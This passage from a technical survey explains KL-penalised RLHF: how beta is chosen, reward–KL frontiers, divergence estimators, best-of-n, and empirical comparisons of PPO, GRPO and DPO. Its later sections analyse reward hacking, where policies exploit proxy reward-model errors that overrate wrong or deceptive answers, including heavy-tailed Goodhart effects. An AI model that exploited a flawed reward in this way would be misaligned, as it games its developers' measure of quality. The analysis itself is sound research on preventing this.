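If low divergence is an objective in its own right, the developer needs a reason to value it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe KL divergence as a proxy for how much of the original model's general ability survives training. On this view, $\beta$ sets how much reward the developer will give up to preserve that ability. Few developers could say in advance what $\beta$ should be, but they can train with several values and choose after seeing the trade-off. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies $\beta$ in this way to compare methods. In the mathematics example, someone might accept $\beta=0.25$ for its 93.2% success rate and decide that gaining the remaining 7 points does not justify another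 0.34 units of divergence.

Instead of penalising KL divergence, the developer can limit it by maximising reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon$, with no penalty for divergence below $\varepsilon$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this problem is equivalent to the penalised one, with $\beta$ as the Lagrange multiplier on the limit. In the example, a limit of 0.474 gives the same policy as $\beta=0.5$. The equivalence also means that the frontier applies to every method, including best-of-n, which uses no penalty.

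*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that training code often adjusts $\beta$ automatically to keep the divergence near a target. The advantage is that doubling all the rewards doubles $\beta$ without changing the policy. But the developer still has to choose the target, and the right one depends on the task. A target of 2 would be pointless for the mathematics problem, where a divergence of 1.61 is enough to reach the best policy.

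For pass-or-fail rewards, Dymetman prefers to set a target success rate, because people can understand it without knowing anything about the reference policy. A target of 90% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, 0.28 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.46 if it succeeds half the time. The developer can estimate the reference policy's success rate from a batch of samples and then calculate $\beta$.

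Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as a prior, meaning a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence for each response. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give $\pi_\beta$. In the mathematics example with $\beta=0.5$, the prior odds of a correct response are 1 to 4, the evidence favours correct responses by a factor of 7.39, and the posterior odds are 1.85 to 1. On this view, training is a form of variational inference, which searches for the network closest to a target distribution. The penalty is part of that inference rather than an addition to reward maximisation.

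Their main argument is that without the penalty, even a perfect reward would push the policy towards giving only the highest-scoring response, and they think a language model should keep a range of responses. The Bayesian view makes that range part of the target. It also distinguishes between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the right one. Finally, it groups training with sampling methods, such as discarding unacceptable responses and drawing again, which samples from the reference policy restricted to acceptable responses.

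The strength of this argument depends on the task. A model that writes stories should keep many possible responses, but variety doesn't help someone who wants the answer to a sum. A developer who wants ten different solutions could reward differences between them directly, as Vector Policy Optimization does in effect. Staying close to the reference policy preserves whatever variety that policy has, which may not be the kind users want.

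On the Bayesian reading, $\beta$ should reflect how far the developer trusts the reward. It should be large when the reward model is unreliable, and it can be near zero when a program checks a numerical answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\beta=1$ is one reference point. The difference between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second, so training at $\beta=1$ multiplies the responses' relative probability by those odds. If people prefer the first response 88% of the time, its probability relative to the second becomes about seven times what it was before training.

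Bayes' rule does not establish that this is the right amount, though, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is not the probability of any observed data. For this reason, Fan calls the calculation a generalised Bayes update. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on choosing such settings and that it did not explain the square-root relation seen in experiments. The Gaussian case and the behaviour near the reference policy now explain part of that relation. Choosing $\beta$ requires judgement under every interpretation, but a target for the divergence or the success rate is easier to check after training than a degree of trust.

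### Other measures of divergence

The concavity argument used only one property of KL divergence, its convexity, so it carries over to other measures. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study a whole family of them, defined by

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

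for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(z)=z\log z$ gives the usual penalty, which much of the literature calls reverse KL. If the derivative $f'$ is invertible and not defined at zero, and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

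| Measure | $f(z)$ | Effect of a high reward on a response's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $z\log z$ | Multiplies it by an exponential function of the reward |
| Forward KL | $-\log z$ | Multiplies it by $\beta/(\lambda-r)$ |
| Mixed chi-squared | $z\log z+(z-1)^2$ | Raises it roughly in proportion to the reward once the increase is large |

Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to any response that the reference policy could give. Mixed chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in probability especially heavily, which limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare response that a faulty reward model scores too highly. Wu and colleagues cite work that adopted mixed chi-squared for this reason.

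The same $\beta$ has very different effects under each measure. In the mathematics example with $\beta=0.25$, the success rate is 93% with reverse KL, 81% with forward KL and 43% with mixed chi-squared. But when the reward takes only two values, all three measures lead to the same set of policies, because each changes the probability of every correct response by the same factor. A developer could reach 81% with any of them by adjusting $\beta$, so the higher success rate does not make reverse KL better. The choice of measure affects the set of available policies only when the reward has three or more levels, since the measures then differ in how much they favour an excellent response over a good one.

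## How close training methods come to the reward–KL frontier

The best policy for each β has an exact formula, so researchers can compare what a training method achieves with what is possible. To trace a method's frontier, they train models with several values of β, or save checkpoints during one run, and have each model answer prompts from outside the training set. Each model gives one point on a graph of average reward against estimated KL divergence. Best-of-n has no β, so they vary n instead.

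### Estimating the divergence

Researchers usually estimate KL divergence by averaging the log ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, over a sample of responses from the trained policy, because there are too many possible responses to list. This estimate is right on average but noisy. For the mathematics problem that the reference policy solves 20% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.5 has a divergence of 0.474, but each correct response gives a log ratio of 1.18 and each wrong one gives −0.82. An estimate from a single response is therefore negative 35% of the time, even though KL divergence can't be. Even with 100 responses, the typical error is about 0.1, a fifth of the true value.

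A common correction adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$, which averages zero, to each log ratio. It works very well in the example, where the two possible values become 0.49 and 0.45. But it does badly when training has made a once-common response very rare, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ is then enormous whenever that response is sampled. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, observed this after training GPT-2, a small model, to write positive film reviews. With one response to each of 512 prompts, the plain estimate was 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the corrected estimate averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

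They propose a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which gets more information out of the same samples. At each position in a sampled response, it calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, where the plain estimate uses only the log ratio of the sampled token. For $M$ responses $y^{(1)},\ldots,y^{(M)}$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})\big).$$

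This estimate is also right on average and never negative, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimate's. It takes little extra computation because the models compute these distributions anyway. In the film-review test, the standard deviation fell to 0.11, about what doubling the number of samples would achieve.

Noise also affects training, because training uses an estimate of the gradient of the KL divergence. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each version of the gradient estimator, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Models trained with the Rao–Blackwellised version made up 76% of the points on the joint Pareto front, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5. The experiment covered only one easy task and one small model, but it means that an algorithm can look worse than it is because of how the code estimates KL.

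Papers also differ in whether they report divergence as an average per token or for the whole response, which is what the frontier formulas use. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the divergence of a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. At 0.02 per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of 2 and a 500-token response has a divergence of 10, so a per-token average doesn't show the extra divergence of a model that has learned to write longer responses.

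### Best-of-n

For continuous rewards without ties, the divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), researchers long treated this formula as exact, until two proofs showed that it is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also derives a bound that is smaller when the returned response is more likely under the reference policy.

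The formula's value can be far from the true divergence. On the mathematics problem, best-of-4 succeeds 59% of the time and has a true divergence of 0.365, but the formula gives 0.636. With a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-n (breaking ties at random) raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so it lies exactly on the frontier. Plotting best-of-4 with the formula's value would put its success rate 13 percentage points below the frontier.

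Best-of-n is also close to optimal if the goal is to beat the reference policy as often as possible. Its win rate against a single reference response is $n/(n+1)$, because all $n+1$ responses are drawn from the reference policy and each is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time, and no policy with the same KL divergence could win more than about 80.4%.

Win rate ignores the size of a win, though. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a response that opens with a token refusal and then provides malicious instructions. It might beat a response that provides them straight away, and still be unsafe. For average reward, best-of-n is generally below the frontier at any finite n. If rewards are Gaussian, the gap is modest:

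| n | KL divergence | Win rate | Reward gain, in standard deviations | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 99.99% | 3.85 | 4.05 |

### Measuring the limit on two tasks

Real rewards are rarely Gaussian, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, estimated the frontier from samples. For each prompt they drew $N$ responses from the reference policy and scored them. Giving each response a weight of $w_i=e^{r_i/\beta}$ imitates the best policy for that β, whose reward and divergence are approximately

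$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\hat R}{\beta}-\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i w_i\Big).$$

Suppose 2 of 10 sampled answers to the mathematics problem are correct. At β = 0.5, each correct answer has a weight of 7.39 and each wrong one has a weight of 1. This gives a success rate of 14.78/22.78, or 64.9%, and a divergence of 0.474. Both match the exact values, and the calculation requires no training. Repeating it for many values of β traces the whole frontier.

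They did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset with Pythia-1B and responding safely to prompts from BeaverTails with Zephyr-7B. For both, they used 10,000 responses per prompt and values of β from 0.01 to 10. They then trained the same models with PPO, GRPO and DPO, in 92 runs with different settings. The table gives the largest reward gain within the range of divergence that the estimated frontier covers.

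| | BeaverTails | Share of limit | TL;DR | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO, best run | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

In their plots, best-of-n is on or near the frontier at every divergence, and the three training methods are well below it throughout.

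The agreement at the high end is partly a result of the estimation method. As β shrinks, the estimate puts all its weight on the best of the 10,000 samples, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns. The estimated divergence also cannot exceed $\log N$, which is 9.21 for 10,000 samples, and the BeaverTails frontier stops at 9.14. That endpoint probably reflects the number of samples, and the true frontier may well continue past it. The middle of the curve is better evidence, because estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincide there.

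The gap for the training methods is too large to be a sampling artefact, but its cause is unclear. The limit assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses to each prompt. Best-of-n comes close because it samples new responses to each prompt and uses the reward model to pick one. A trained network has to handle new prompts with one set of parameters, so some of the gap may be a failure to generalise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that training may use too few responses per prompt. One pair of GRPO runs provides a weak test of this. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 64, with the other listed settings unchanged, raised the gain only from 2.066 to 2.083. DPO is at a further disadvantage in this comparison because its training never uses the reward model that scores it.

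Tuning matters about as much as the choice of method. On BeaverTails, the PPO runs gained between 0.92 and 2.08. At β = 0.01, raising DPO's learning rate tenfold cut its gain from 1.69 to 0.52. Two GRPO runs with identical listed settings gained 2.104 and 1.909, a difference six times as large as GRPO's lead over PPO.

When PPO and GRPO were rerun with five random seeds, the area under the curve of reward against divergence was stable on BeaverTails, at 4.8 to 5.1 for PPO and 3.8 to 4.2 for GRPO. It varied more on TL;DR, from 1.7 to 2.4 for PPO and from 1.3 to 2.0 for GRPO. PPO had larger areas on both tasks, although GRPO has the higher gains in the table above. An area of 2.4 over the TL;DR divergence range would also require an average gain of 0.30, which is higher than the peak of any listed PPO run, so the seed test probably used a different range or scale. I would not use these data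 to rank PPO against GRPO.

Best-of-n is not a practical replacement for training at the high end of the frontier, where it needed nearly 10,000 responses per query, each scored by the reward model. A small n is practical, and in the Gaussian case best-of-16 achieves almost half the gain of best-of-10,000.

### Why other comparisons disagree

In the 2023 experiments that introduced DPO, DPO's reward–KL frontier on film reviews strictly dominated PPO's, even when PPO trained on the true reward. In the Apple results, PPO's frontier is better than DPO's on BeaverTails, and the two are almost the same on TL;DR.

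A change of vertical axis may explain part of the conflict. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, compared fine-tuning methods on film reviews and counted how many points each one supplied to the joint Pareto front:

| Method | Win rate against KL | Average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
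| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

DPO looks far better than PPO by win rate but clearly worse by average reward. DPO learns only which of two responses is better, so it makes sense that it wins often but by small margins.

Variational best-of-n and BoNBoN both train a model to imitate best-of-n, so that users wait for one response instead of n. The variational version comes close to maximising

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log F(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

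where $F(y)$ is the share of reference responses that score below $y$. This is ordinary penalised training with $\log F$ as the reward and $1/(n-1)$ as β. Since $F$ depends only on how responses rank, stretching the reward scale changes nothing. Estimating $F$ takes extra samples before training, but 200 per prompt were enough. Best-of-n itself still had the best frontier, even though Amini and colleagues plotted it with the upper bound on its divergence, which can only make it look worse. On Reddit summaries, the imitation beat PPO when the models sampled cautiously, at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and roughly matched it at higher temperatures.

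Other new algorithms have not clearly moved the frontier. KL-regularised Q-learning estimates the value of each possible next token and derives the policy from those values. Brown and colleagues used it to train Pythia-1B on summarisation and dialogue. The method's frontier was similar to PPO's, and they attributed most of the differences to noise. GPT-4o mini preferred its answers to PPO's at every β, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per task.

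*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* reports a better frontier than PPO or GRPO for its method, DAR, but its graph doesn't show how close DAR comes to the reward–KL frontier. The horizontal axis is the divergence that DAR penalises, which is measured from a blend of the reference policy and the current policy. In some of the paper's tests, the reference policy had a weight of 0.1 in that blend. At that weight, a policy that has stopped changing and is 10 units from the reference would appear at 1 or lower. DAR did well on other measures. GPT-4-Turbo preferred its answers to the starting model's 92% of the time, compared with 85% for GRPO.

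### When the reward is wrong

All these graphs plot a proxy reward. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against proxy reward models and scored the results with a separate "gold" model that stood in for real preferences. As the KL divergence grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

A small change to the mathematics problem produces the same pattern. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are wrong but receive 1.5 from the reward model, 20% are correct and receive 1, and the rest receive 0.

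| Policy | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.22 | 20% |
| β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 39% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 60% |
| β = 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.08 | 69% |
| β = 0.1 | 3.88 | 1.44 | 12% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 83% |

Closeness to the proxy frontier is a poor guide to quality when the reward model has exploitable mistakes. The five policies above best-of-16 are all on the proxy frontier, and the one with the highest proxy reward is the worst. Best-of-16 is slightly below the frontier but gives far more correct answers than the policy at a similar divergence. Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so how much the model overrates the deceptive ones makes no difference. It also cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N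 for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this limit to bound the damage from reward errors.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact expression for the loss. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\delta$ the proxy's error on each response. Let $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ be the best policies for the true reward and the proxy at the same β. Their result is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r^*]=-\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{\delta/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^{\delta/\beta}]}\right).$$

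Errors in the proxy reward do harm when they inflate the scores of worse responses, and the effect grows exponentially with 1/β. In the example, training favours a deceptive response over a correct one by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1.

Averaging several reward models helps if their mistakes are independent. If one model of four gives the deceptive responses 1.5 and the others give them 0, the average is 0.375, well below the score of a correct answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with independent errors that average to zero, the expected loss of true reward shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models. But the constant in their bound can be around five billion times the other terms for rewards up to 1 at β = 0.1, so the theorem is little help in deciding how many models to use. If all four models make the same mistake, the average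 is still 1.5. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry because developers often build such groups of reward models from one base model.

The way developers collect comparisons can also create errors. If annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, Bradley–Terry training leaves the gap between the two groups undetermined. Adding 2 to the score of every refusal would fit the data equally well, but at β = 0.5 it would multiply the odds of a refusal over an answer by about 55. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend asking people how much better one response is than the other. Comparing some answers with refusals would be a simpler way to fix this particular problem.

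A KL penalty gives no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overratings are rare but not nearly as rare as under a Gaussian. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in $10^{12}$ by at least a million points. A policy that gives such responses one time in 10,000, and otherwise copies the reference policy, gains about 100 points of proxy reward. Its divergence is at most $10^{-4}\times\ln 10^{12}$, or 0.003. It would therefore beat the reference policy at almost any value of β, although its real quality has hardly changed. With Gaussian errors, the divergence needed to reach such extremes grows with the square of the error, so the penalty eventually outweighs the gain. The open reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* seemed to have light tails, and a reward with fixed upper and lower limits would also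 limit how much a policy could gain this way.

### What the divergence leaves out

The horizontal axis is also a proxy, used to estimate how much a model has kept of its other abilities, but the divergence counts every change in probability, whether or not it matters. If a model starts ending every answer with a phrase that the reference policy used once in a thousand answers, the divergence is at least 6.9, even though the model has lost no abilities. If it instead starts always refusing 1% of prompts, where the reference policy refused once in a thousand times, that adds only 0.07 to the average divergence.

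The measurement also covers only the prompts in the test. A model that has changed very little on Reddit summaries may have changed more on translation or arithmetic, and the TL;DR frontier would not show this. The Apple experiments report reward and divergence but no tests of other abilities. A developer who wants to know what a model has forgotten would need to test those abilities directly.

Although KL divergence is a rough measure, the evidence favours keeping the KL penalty when training with learned rewards. Some recent training with verifiable rewards drops it. Without regularisation towards the reference policy, DAR training on a helpfulness task led to needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked the token that ends a response.

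The Apple runs on TL;DR support the same conclusion. GRPO runs with β of 0.001 or less gained between 0.175 and 0.225, while those with β of 0.03 or more gained between 0.249 and 0.282. Other settings also varied, but both groups had the same range of divergence available. The penalty therefore seems to do more than stop training early, because runs with a stronger penalty tended to produce better policies at a given distance from the reference policy.
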